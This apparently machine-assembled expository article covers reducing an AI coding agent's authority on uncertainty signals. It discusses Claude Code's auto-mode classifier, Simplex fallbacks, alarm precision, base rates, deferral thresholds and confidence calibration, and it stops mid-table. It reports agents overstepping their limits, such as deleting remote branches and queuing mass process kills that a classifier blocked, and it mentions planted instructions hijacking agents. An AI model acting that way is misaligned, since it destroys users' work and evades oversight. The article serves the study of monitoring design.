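# Reducing an AI system's authority on uncertainty signals before any failure is observed

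## What it means to lower an AI's authority before it fails

An AI system's authority is what it may do without approval from a person or another system. Operators often reduce that authority after a mistake, but they can also reduce it earlier, when a measurement suggests that a mistake has become more likely, and hand the work to a person or a simpler system. Control engineers have paired capable controllers with simple backups since the 1990s. Developers of language model agents, which run commands, edit files and call other services on a user's behalf, now have to design a similar switch with much less information to base it on.

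Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one example. In its "auto mode", the default for new sessions on several paid plans since August 2026, the agent runs most commands without asking the user first. A second model, the classifier, checks each potentially harmful command before it runs and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. After one block, the agent usually finds a safer route. After three in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If no user is present, the program stops, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The blocked commands never ran, so the agent may lose its freedom to act without approval before it has done any damage.

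That loss is a demotion, a reduction of authority. A demotion can cover one action (a single block), one session (the return to manual approval) or an open-ended period, as when an administrator turns auto mode off for a whole organisation. The fallback is whatever takes over, in this case the user or a safe stop. The classifier is a monitor, a separate program, model or person that watches the system and produces a signal. The count of blocks is an uncertainty signal, a measurement available before the outcome that designers treat as a sign that failure is more likely. The trigger is the rule that turns this signal into a demotion, in this case three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

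Designers draw uncertainty signals from three main sources. The first is the system's own confidence. In an example from *From Craft to Constitution* (2025), an agent with low confidence in its summary of a text has to pause while a person reviews the summary. The second is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system meets in use and those it met in training or testing. A detector might fire when a coding agent opens a project in a language that its testers hardly covered. The third is disagreement between monitors that check the same action. Claude Code's classifier has a similar arrangement, in which a fast first stage errs towards blocking and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged. If the two stages disagree, the command runs, whereas a disagreement trigger would treat the split as a warning.

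### The Simplex architecture

These triggers descend from the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way for factories and defence systems to change their software while running. Operators were refusing upgrades because a bug could halt the plant, and the usual protection, several computers voting on each output, made the problem worse. Engineers had to upgrade a majority of the computers, because otherwise the old version outvoted the new one, but then a bug in the new version brought down the system. Under Simplex, one computer leads while the others check whether it keeps to a fixed set of constraints. If most of them find a violation, the leader loses control.

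*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the three standard parts of later versions of the Simplex architecture. The advanced controller performs well but is unverified, and today it is often a neural network. The baseline controller is simple, and engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe when it takes over in any of a known set of states. The decision module switches control from the advanced controller to the baseline. In the classic design, the baseline then keeps control permanently, and handing control back is a separate problem.

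Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program can rearrange the list but is prevented from adding, deleting or altering items. A quick check then tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program overruns its time limit, the system uses the slow one, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does. With a physical machine, there may be no way to tell whether a given command is correct, so Simplex instead checks where the command would take the machine. If the command might lead to instability, the decision module rejects it. Otherwise, Sha writes, "we give it the benefit of doubt", and the module accepts the command.

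Checking only whether the next state is safe isn't enough. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that physical systems have inertia, so by the time the next state looks bad it may be too late to correct. Phan and colleagues use a ground rover whose baseline controller brakes as hard as it can. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. With a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 4 metres to stop from 4 metres per second and 16 metres from twice that speed. The recoverable region is the set of states in which the nearest obstacle is farther away than the braking distance.

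Let f(s, u) be the state that follows state s under command u, and let b(s) be the baseline's command. The recoverable region R contains no unsafe state, and whenever s is in R, f(s, b(s)) is in R too. The decision module switches to the baseline whenever the advanced controller's command would lead outside R. Every accepted command therefore leads to a state in R, and so does the baseline's replacement for a rejected one. A system that starts in R never leaves it, and so never reaches an unsafe state, whatever the advanced controller commands.

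That argument doesn't depend on the quality of the advanced controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. An F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up. Its rule compares the projected recovery path with the terrain and doesn't depend on whether the pilot is awake. An uncertainty trigger might instead have measured the pilot's grip or eye movements and taken over, at any altitude, on a guess that the pilot was no longer fit to fly.

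Simplex switches when the physical state nears a boundary from which engineers can prove recovery, whereas an uncertainty trigger switches on an estimate of the system's competence. The difference matters for AI agents because Simplex needs a model of how the machine moves, an agreed set of unsafe states and a fallback with known limits, and these are only sometimes available for AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the Simplex pattern for controllers built on large pretrained models, but those controllers still act on a physical plant whose future behaviour a computer can analyse. By contrast, no equation gives the consequences of deleting a shared code branch. According to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents fail through deviations in probabilistic reasoning and lapses in following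 protocol, and how to adapt Simplex to such failures remains an open question. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes collective checks on AI-made changes to cloud infrastructure, describes the resulting assurance as "probabilistic and calibration-dependent".

A Simplex monitor may intervene when it doesn't need to, but if its model of the system is correct, it won't fail to intervene when it should. An uncertainty trigger can make both kinds of error, so its designer has to count how often each one happens.

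### Measuring a trigger

Take an invented monitor that watches 1,000 commands, of which 20 would cause a failure if they ran.

| | Would fail | Would go well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| Trigger stays silent | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of coming failures for which the trigger fires in time (15 of 20, or 75%). The false alarm rate is the share of cases that would have gone well in which the trigger fires (49 of 980, or 5%). Alarm precision is the share of alarms that would precede a failure if nobody acted (15 of 64, or about 23%). So a trigger with a false alarm rate of only 5% can be wrong more than three-quarters of the time when it fires. Precision is also hard to measure, because a demotion that works prevents the failure that would have shown the alarm was right.

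Calibration and discrimination describe the signal behind the trigger. A monitor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten commands given a 10% chance of failure actually fail. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks failures above successes. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the monitor in the table gives only two scores, fire and silent, its AUROC is 0.85.

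A signal can be well calibrated but fail to rank commands by risk, or the reverse. A monitor that gives every command a 2% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 cases, but its AUROC is 0.5, so no threshold can separate the commands that fail from those that succeed. Dividing every probability from a good monitor by ten preserves the ranking but ruins the calibration. A trigger meant to fire at a 30% chance of failure would then never fire, because no probability could exceed 10%.

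Anthropic publishes two of these measures for an early version of its classifier. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its user's wishes, it detected 83%, a figure that rests on about nine misses. Both measures describe single blocks, not the rule of three or twenty. They also can't be used to calculate alarm precision, because Anthropic gathered the 52 cases separately and they don't show how common such actions are in ordinary use.

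### Three positions on when to act

Claude Code combines fixed permissions, a judgment on each command and a count of commands already blocked. People who design or criticise such systems disagree about which of these should be relied on most.

One reason to act on early signals is that some failures can't be undone. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and another that attempted migrations on a production database. In a more recent case at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software in a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. If the operator had waited for a failure, the first evidence would have been the loss itself. Hobbs and colleagues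 describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't yet broken a rule against hitting walls, but no driver can prevent the crash. An operator who waits for an AI to break a rule will likewise act too late to prevent the damage.

Better rules would help only against failures that someone foresaw. According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), language-model agents can fail in open-ended ways that designers can't list in advance. A general sign of trouble might catch some failures that no rule covers. When the demotion is mild, a mistaken one also does little harm. For example, a wrongly blocked command in Claude Code typically leads to a single retry. The position depends on the signal carrying some information about failure and on the fallback being ready to take over.

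People who would wait for an observed failure or a broken rule doubt that first condition. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these settings, the motion became very unlike anything in training, but the pole stayed safely upright. Lowering the controller's authority whenever the motion was unfamiliar would therefore have restricted a controller that was still balancing the pole. The researchers prefer to predict whether the system will break a stated safety rule, which still gives advance warning, but of a specific problem. Their method assumes that the monitor knows the system's state and surroundings without error, which is true of few agents' monitors.

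Unnecessary demotions also do harm. Mehmood and colleagues note that safety alone is trivial to achieve, since a decision module can reject every new command. When the F-16 system was in development, one pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch it off and lose its protection. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and they aimed to have it act only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Lin, Mitsch and colleagues made a similar choice in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) for a simulated racing car controlled by a neural network. If the car is no longer certain to reach its next waypoint but faces no imminent collision, the network keeps driving. The fallback steps in only when the car is in danger of colliding or running off the track. These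 examples support waiting until a well-chosen threshold is crossed more than they support waiting for a crash. Where a failure would be minor and reversible, though, waiting for one does little harm and provides a fact instead of an estimate.

The remaining view is that designers should fix authority in advance by the stakes and reversibility of each action, whatever the signals show. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) argues for least authority on the grounds that an agent that can't call arbitrary tools can't turn a slip of reasoning into a safety incident. Much of Claude Code already works this way. Reading files needs no check, and neither do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination falls under a "hard deny" that the classifier should never approve. Anthropic's documentation describes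 how to require a human checkpoint for pushes and pull requests, which move code from the user's machine to a shared repository. The company still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Sorting actions by reversibility is perhaps the closest a coding agent comes to having a recoverable region, and it doesn't require estimating the agent's competence.

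*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) turns this view into a rule that low confidence may reduce an agent's autonomy, but an independent check is required however high the confidence is. A single score is dangerous because good marks in one area can offset a serious fault in another. Zabolotnii cites a software vendor's introductory example that quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three risk probabilities reaches 0.6. If nothing else looks wrong, a message with an 85% chance of being a request for credentials scores 0.38, so it passes.

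In Zabolotnii's own test on 174 synthetic coding cases, a score rule with example weights let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. With weights tuned in hindsight, the score matched a set of separate mandatory checks in every case. This is because, in this setting, the two rules agree if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, so that any one warning is enough to refuse. The mandatory checks did worse on a further set of cases, written by another vendor's model that had not seen the rules. The checks and the tuned score each let through 35 of the 79 actions they should have blocked, because no detector existed for what was wrong with those actions.

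## When a warning justifies demotion: costs, base rates and false alarms

An alarm justifies a demotion if letting the AI carry on would cost more, on average, than switching to the fallback. Suppose that a failure costs L, and that a flagged case fails with probability p if nobody intervenes. Carrying on then costs pL on average. Switching costs c for the use of the fallback, such as a reviewer's time, plus qL, where q is the chance that the fallback fails on a flagged case too. Switching is cheaper when c + qL is less than pL, and dividing by L gives the demotion threshold:

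demote if p > q + c/L

If the trigger is binary, p is the alarm precision. When a signal instead gives each case its own calibrated probability of failure, that probability is p.

C. K. Chow worked out an early form of this rule in 1970, to decide when a pattern-recognition classifier should decline to classify an input. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state it in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the classifier should abstain when its expected loss on the input exceeds a fixed penalty for rejecting it. Chow's rule has no term for a fallback that fails, so it corresponds to q = 0, where the threshold is c/L. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same threshold for language-model agents that either act on a prediction or pass the decision to a person. There, the person's preference defines the right answer, so q is zero by construction. If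 an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 25%.

A real reviewer can be wrong. If the reviewer's probability of error, q, is the same for every case, Chow's rule still works once the designer adds the expected loss from those errors to the cost of rejecting, which becomes c + qL. If q varies from case to case, the problem is deferral. Mao (2025) notes in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* that abstention is a special case of deferral with a single expert and a constant cost.

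The formula also needs L and c in the same unit. Review is easy to price. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) multiplies the reviewers' time by their hourly rate. The loss from a leaked customer database is harder to price. Franc and colleagues prove that an operator can avoid pricing rejection by setting either a maximum average loss on the cases the AI keeps or a minimum share of cases it must handle. A risk-coverage curve plots that loss against that share. Under either limit, the best rule is still a threshold on expected loss.

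### The same detector at two base rates

If L = 100, c = 2 and q = 5%, the threshold is 5% + 2/100 = 7%. The detector catches 80% of coming failures and has a false alarm rate of 5%. Whether the probability of failure after an alarm exceeds the threshold depends on how common failures are, as these figures for 10,000 cases show.

| | 1% of cases fail | 0.1% of cases fail |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on cases that would fail | 80 | 8 |
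| False alarms | 495 | about 500 |
| Alarm precision | 13.9% | 1.6% |
| Cost of flagged cases if the AI carries on | 8,000 | 800 |
| Cost of flagged cases if every alarm causes a demotion | 4,025 | about 3,550 |

Acting on every alarm halves the loss from the flagged cases at the higher failure rate but more than quadruples it at the lower rate, even though the detector is equally good at both.

The comparison is quicker in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of failure by its likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 80/5 = 16. The 7% threshold is equivalent to odds of 7 to 93. If 1% of cases fail, the initial odds are 1 to 99, and an alarm must multiply them by about 7.5 to reach the threshold. If 0.1% fail, the initial odds are 1 to 999, and the alarm must multiply them by about 75. A detector with a likelihood ratio of 16 breaks even when about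 one case in 214 fails.

In the second case, reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more failures. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the likelihood ratio to 80, while even perfect detection would raise it only to 20. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) likewise concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of software that detects break-ins.

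The early version of Claude Code's classifier is strong by this measure. Anthropic's figures of 83% detection and 0.4% false alarms give a likelihood ratio of about 200. With a 7% threshold, its blocks would be justified if at least one action in about 2,800 overstepped the user's wishes, assuming the 52 real cases Anthropic tested were typical.

Other agent monitors provide much less evidence. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors to recognise sessions where planted instructions had taken over an agent. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 4. On a test set made up half of attacks, the same detector would have a precision of about 80%. Test sets with such high shares of attacks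 are normal in this field. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied the share.

Even at a known base rate, the precision isn't fixed, because some harmless sessions look more like attacks than others. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the share of these difficult harmless sessions, precision at a 2% attack rate moved between 3.9% and 11.7%. With a 7% threshold, that alone would decide whether demotion pays. (Their detectors score finished sessions, so as they stand they could only limit an agent's next session.)

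Monitors for ordinary failures also raise many false alarms when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a monitor for agents that stop early but still give a fluent final answer. When set to flag 10% of successful runs, it catches 63% of failed ones. If 5% of runs fail, 25% of its alarms are correct, and if 1% fail, only 6% are. They recommend using it to rank runs for review, which directs reviewers to the most likely failures without treating each alarm as proof of failure.

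A false alarm rate measured on one model also may not hold for another. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, calibrated a monitor on healthy runs of one model, then applied it to a model from another family doing the same tasks. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC fell to about chance. After recalibration on the new model, its AUROC was 0.885. An operator who upgrades the agent's model therefore has to measure the likelihood ratio again.

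### How good the fallback is, and how bad the harm

The value of q should be the fallback's error rate on the cases that trigger alarms, not its average error rate. Those cases are harder than average, and what is hard for the AI is often hard for its replacement. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) gave 257 programming tasks to a small model and to a larger one from the same family. The larger model failed 19% of all the tasks, but it failed 43 (44%) of the 97 that the small model had failed, which are the tasks a perfect alarm would have flagged. It failed only 6 (about 4%) of the 160 tasks that the small model had solved.

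Real alarms flag some cases the AI would get wrong and some it would get right, so q depends on the alarm's precision. Suppose the fallback in the worked example failed at Shaikh's rates, on 44% of the cases the AI would get wrong and 4% of the rest. If the AI would get 1% of all cases wrong, the fallback's error rate would be about 4% overall but about 9% on flagged cases. Demotion would still be worthwhile, but it would save only about 2.5 per alarm. A designer who used the fallback's average error rate would have expected it to save 7.8.

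Irreversible harm raises L, because nobody can recover any of the loss, and a larger L lowers the threshold. In the worked example, raising L from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 7% to 5.2%, but no increase in L can bring it below q. The alarms with 1.6% precision therefore never justify switching to a fallback that causes the same harm 5% of the time, though they might justify switching to one that can't cause it. If the fallback refuses to delete the database, q is zero for that harm, and with L = 1,000 the threshold drops to 0.2%. So for irreversible actions, the designer gains more from a fallback that leaves things as they are than from pairing a very sensitive trigger with a fallible fallback. Refusing has its own drawbacks, which belong in c.

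### False alarms over a long task

The false alarm rate also depends on what the designer counts as a case. Anthropic's 0.4% is per action. In a session of 200 independent harmless actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%. To keep that chance to 1% per session, the rate per action would have to be about 0.005%. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) makes the same conversion for monitors that check a model's answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one). For answers of about 120 tokens, a false alarm rate of 1% per answer requires roughly 0.01% per token.

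Claude Code allows for this by counting blocks before it demotes the agent. If false alarms were independent, the three in a row that trigger a demotion would happen in about one 200-action session in 80,000. They probably aren't independent, because an agent whose harmless command has just been blocked will often try something similar, and the classifier may block that for the same reason. At the same rate per action, this clustering would lower the chance of at least one false alarm in a session below 55%, but raise the chance of three in a row far above one in 80,000.

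Waiting for further evidence is still a sensible response when failures are rare. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring them makes the detector useless. In the worked example, two independent alarms would multiply the odds of failure by 16 × 16 = 256, well above the 75 needed when 0.1% of cases fail. But requiring both alarms would catch only 64% of failures, and the AI would keep its authority until the second alarm.

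Statisticians study the trade-off between false alarms and delay under the name of sequential change detection. A common procedure, CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed, never lets the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when it passes a set level. The review *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that a higher level means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that when γ, the average number of steps between false alarms, is large, the average delay can't be much shorter than (ln γ)/D. Here D is the average evidence that each step supplies after the change, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. To keep false alarms that rare, a detector has to collect about ln γ units of evidence before raising an alarm, and it collects D per step. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer, from one in 100 steps to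 one in 10,000, therefore only doubles the minimum delay.

Real detectors do much worse than this limit. Itkin tested several on model answers in which people had marked the hallucinations, meaning statements that the source text didn't support. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The fastest detector took 11.5 tokens on the hallucinations it caught, and it caught only 24% of them. The others were slower and caught between 21% and 40%. Most of the gap came from the score, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the underlying features. Itkin shows that rescaling the score can't recover the rest.

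For an agent, an alarm that comes after the damage counts as a miss. Dubey tested a CUSUM-style monitor on other researchers' records of agent runs. It detected about half of the failures in which at least nine steps remained after things started to go wrong, and none of those with three steps or fewer remaining. The first group made up 7% of failures and the second 61%. Overall, the monitor caught 4.8% of failures when set for 5% false alarms, even though it ranked runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745.

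### Asking for help partway through

Shaikh's paper applies these ideas to pairs of agents in which a cheap junior model can hand a task to a stronger senior model while it is still working. After each step, a separate estimator uses signals such as the junior's uncertainty about its next token to update the chance that its finished answer will be right. The cost model has three parts: a small cost k for each junior step, a one-off cost c for escalating, and a loss L for a wrong final answer. Shaikh writes q for the chance that the senior is right. With q as the chance that it is wrong, as in the formula above, and r junior steps still to go, the simplest rule becomes:

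escalate if p > q + c/L − rk/L

The simple rule for escalating a task uses the demotion threshold less the cost of the work that escalation saves. It compares escalating now with finishing the task, but leaves out the option of waiting one more step to learn more. In a simulation where the junior was right 60% of the time and the senior 90%, the simple rule escalated 62% of tasks at the first token, when there was almost no evidence. A policy that accounted for the value of waiting escalated 40% of tasks in total, and was both more accurate (96.0% against 93.4%) and cheaper. Shaikh proves that the best policy is always a threshold on the estimated chance of success, though the threshold can move up or down during the task. The proof assumes that successive signals are independent given the outcome, which isn't true of real tokens.

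The paper's main result bounds the regret, the extra loss from acting on an imperfect estimate. For a decision at a given step using the simple rule's threshold, the regret is at most L times the average gap between the estimated probability and the best probability obtainable from the same signals. The estimate adds loss only when the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The added loss is then L times the distance from the best probability to the threshold, which can't exceed the gap between the two probabilities. With L = 100 and an average gap of three percentage points, the regret could be as high as 3 per case, more than the loss of 2 from using the fallback in the worked example.

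Shaikh concludes that calibration is the limiting factor, and that improving it matters more than devising a cleverer decision rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) had already shown that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The accuracy of these estimates matters most near the threshold, because the decision depends only on which side of it a case falls. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the rejection cost is 0.2, so any probability above 0.8 leads to the same choice.

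But calibration alone isn't enough, since a calibrated estimator can still fail to rank tasks by risk. Shaikh therefore recommends minimising the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, which penalises poor discrimination as well as poor calibration. The bound also takes the signals as given. When Shaikh gave 30% of failures the same signals as successes in another simulation, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior escalated less often because those failures looked like good work. Recalibration would lower all the estimates, but only a better signal could distinguish those failures from successes.

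On the 257 programming tasks, escalating partway through an answer raised accuracy to about 75%, from 62.3% for the junior alone. The two models together generated slightly fewer tokens than the junior did alone. Letting the junior finish and then escalating its least certain answers took 41% more tokens than the junior alone. A senior token counts the same as a junior token here, although the senior is more than four times the size, so it is doubtful that escalating partway used less compute than the junior alone. The test also used only one pair of models and a constant threshold.

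An agent that decides for itself when to escalate can also go wrong by applying a bad threshold to a good probability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight language models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, without stating any costs, and recorded when the models passed it to a person. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at an accuracy of 53%, which would suit errors that cost about twice as much as an escalation. GPT-5-nano did so at 91%, which would suit errors that cost eleven times as much. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju stated that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, a small Qwen model made the lower-cost choice 63.9% of the time, barely up from 62.0%. It reached 78.8% only when it could also reason at length. An operator who knows the costs can avoid the problem by computing the threshold outside the model.

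### What else a false alarm costs

The worked example charged 2 for each use of the fallback, as if a false alarm wasted only some time. Several other costs belong in c or q:

- Reviewers have limited capacity. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model monitors, warns that frequent false alarms can overwhelm human oversight. Once a queue forms, each false alarm delays the review of a real one, and people who see mostly false alarms pay less attention to the next.
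- The fallback can spoil work that was going well, as the larger model would have done on 6 of the 160 tasks that the smaller one had solved. Dubey counts this damage explicitly in a test that rolled failing runs back to an earlier step and tried again. The repair rescued 25 of 120 runs and broke none, but only because the checks that triggered it, which recomputed totals from the agent's own data, had no false alarms in that test.
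- Users may switch the monitor off, as the F-16 pilot warned.
- An attacker may learn to set off the alarm on purpose. In the attacks that Abbasi and colleagues study, the attacker writes some of the text the agent reads, and the length of that text is one of the features their detectors use. Anyone who can push the score over the threshold can take the agent out of service.

The switch can also cause a failure. An agent that loses its authority halfway through a database migration may leave some tables in the old format and some in the new, which can be worse than finishing or never starting. The replacement may not know what the agent has already done, so it might send a payment twice. In Shaikh's design, the junior passes on its reasoning, tool results and evidence as text because the senior can't read its internal state, so anything the junior leaves out is lost. Simplex avoids much of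 this danger by switching while the machine is still inside its recoverable region, but an uncertainty trigger can fire when no fallback can safely take over.

The formula can include this hazard. If the switch itself has a 1% chance of causing a failure as costly as the one it should prevent, the threshold in the worked example rises from 7% to 8%. If the chance is 10% in the middle of a migration, the threshold rises to 17%, and even the alarms with 13.9% precision no longer justify an immediate switch. The designer could instead let the agent finish the migration or roll it back before it loses its authority, as long as neither step could cause the failure that the alarm is meant to predict.

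## Using the system's confidence as the trigger

The demotion threshold applies to a probability of failure, and the easiest source for that probability is the AI system itself. A language model can give a confidence score for each answer or action, and its authority can be reduced when the score drops below a set level. This works only if failure is more likely when confidence is low, and if confidence drops before the damage occurs.

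### Where the number comes from

The simplest method is to prompt the model to give its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This takes almost no extra computation and works with any model, but the number is generated text, and nothing ensures that it matches how often the model is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, cites evidence that training on human preferences can make stated confidence less reliable and more inflated.

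A developer with access to the model's output probabilities can use those instead. If the model gives the four tokens of a command probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.99, their product is 0.42. Products shrink as text gets longer, so many methods take the geometric mean, which is 0.81 here. Others take the lowest value, 0.5. The same command can therefore look safe or doubtful depending on the formula. Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording. If a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", each gets a lower probability even though the answer is the same.

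Another method runs the model several times on the same task and measures how much the results agree. It needs no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the compute required, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look confident. An agent also can't repeat a real action, such as sending a payment, just to compare results, so the extra runs have to take place in a sandbox.

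*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared these methods on five models and four sets of tool-use tasks, including simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Bouchard and Chauhan took the best AUROC from each kind of method for each model and task set. These averaged 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for asking the model and 0.71 for agreement between the actions in repeated runs. Picking the best variant afterwards inflates all three averages, and no method worked across all models and task sets.

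Some signals even tended to be higher in failed runs than in successful ones. When Bouchard and Chauhan scored each GPT-4o-mini run by its least confident turn, the AUROC was 0.72 on the shop tasks but 0.24 on the telecoms tasks, where successful runs usually scored lower than failed ones. A trigger tuned on the shop tasks would therefore have tended to demote successful telecoms runs before failed ones. The telecoms figure rests on only 12 successful runs, but it wasn't the only such result. Of 240 combinations of token-probability score, model and task set, 21 had a 95% confidence interval for the AUROC entirely below 0.5, where about six would be expected if the scores carried no information.

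A more practical limitation of agreement between runs is that most of Bouchard and Chauhan's agreement scores compare completed runs, whereas a live trigger needs a score before the next action. When they held the conversation fixed and resampled only GPT-4o-mini's next action on the airline tasks, the AUROC was at most 0.59.

### Selective prediction and what it guarantees

In selective prediction, the system keeps only the cases where its confidence meets a threshold. Raising the threshold moves the system along the risk-coverage curve, reducing the share of cases it keeps (coverage) and, if the confidence signal is informative, the share of those on which it fails (risk). In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 held-out tasks fail.

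| Confidence needed to keep a task | Coverage | Failures among kept tasks | Risk | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 104 of 800 | 13% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 35 of 500 | 7% | 83% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 12 of 300 | 4% | 94% | 64% |

The 7% demotion threshold from the earlier worked example should apply to the failure rate within each confidence band, not to the average across all kept tasks. The row with a risk of 7% shows that average for 500 kept tasks. The 200 of them with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 account for 23 of the failures, a rate of 11.5%, so the fallback should take those 200, and the AI should keep only the tasks above 0.9.

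A threshold picked because it did well on these tasks will do slightly worse on others. To get a guarantee, the operator has to set the threshold first and then test it on fresh tasks. If 12 of 300 newly kept tasks fail, an exact binomial calculation (the Clopper–Pearson bound) gives 95% confidence that the true risk is no higher than about 6.4%. To claim a risk below 1% at the same confidence level, the operator needs 299 kept tasks without a failure, because a system with a 1% failure rate would pass that test just under 5% of the time.

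The same arithmetic can cap false alarms. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, built a trigger that stops small agents early in a crafting game and a simulated online shop. After each of the first six rounds, a simple classifier reads the model's internal activations and ends the run if failure looks too likely. The user chooses what share of the runs that would have succeeded must survive all six checks. That share can't be calculated from each check's pass rate alone, because two checks that each pass 98% of these runs will together pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore search 46,656 combinations of settings, freeze the best one and certify it on separate data. Certifying 99% survival takes at least 299 successful runs, however good the classifier is. With a 90% target, the trigger saved up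 to 60% of the tokens the agent would have generated.

A cap on false alarms doesn't guarantee that the trigger will detect anything, since a trigger that never fires also meets the cap. Caps on false alarms and on risk both hold on average over future cases from the same source as the test data, so a cap on risk doesn't guarantee anything about a particular task.

Even this guarantee can fail under distribution shift. Suppose that, among tasks kept at a confidence of 0.9, familiar ones fail 1% of the time and a new kind, which the model misjudges, fails 20% of the time. If 2% of the kept tasks in the test are of the new kind, the measured risk is about 1.4%. If their share in use is 30%, the risk is 6.7%. The model and the threshold haven't changed, and the confidence scores may look the same too, so the operator can't tell from the signal that the guarantee has lapsed. An agent also causes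 some of the shift itself, because each action changes what it sees next. Guarantees of this type usually assume that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Lin and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for the steps of a single run. It can still hold when each whole run counts as one case, as it does for Ruan and colleagues, provided the mix of tasks stays the same.

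### Overconfidence and the limits of recalibration

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software projects. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each finished patch, without being able to run the tests, and estimated the chance that it was correct. In a separate condition, an agent estimated the chance of success from the task description and the code before any work began.

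| Model | Mean predicted success, finished patch | Actual success | AUROC, finished patch | AUROC, before starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
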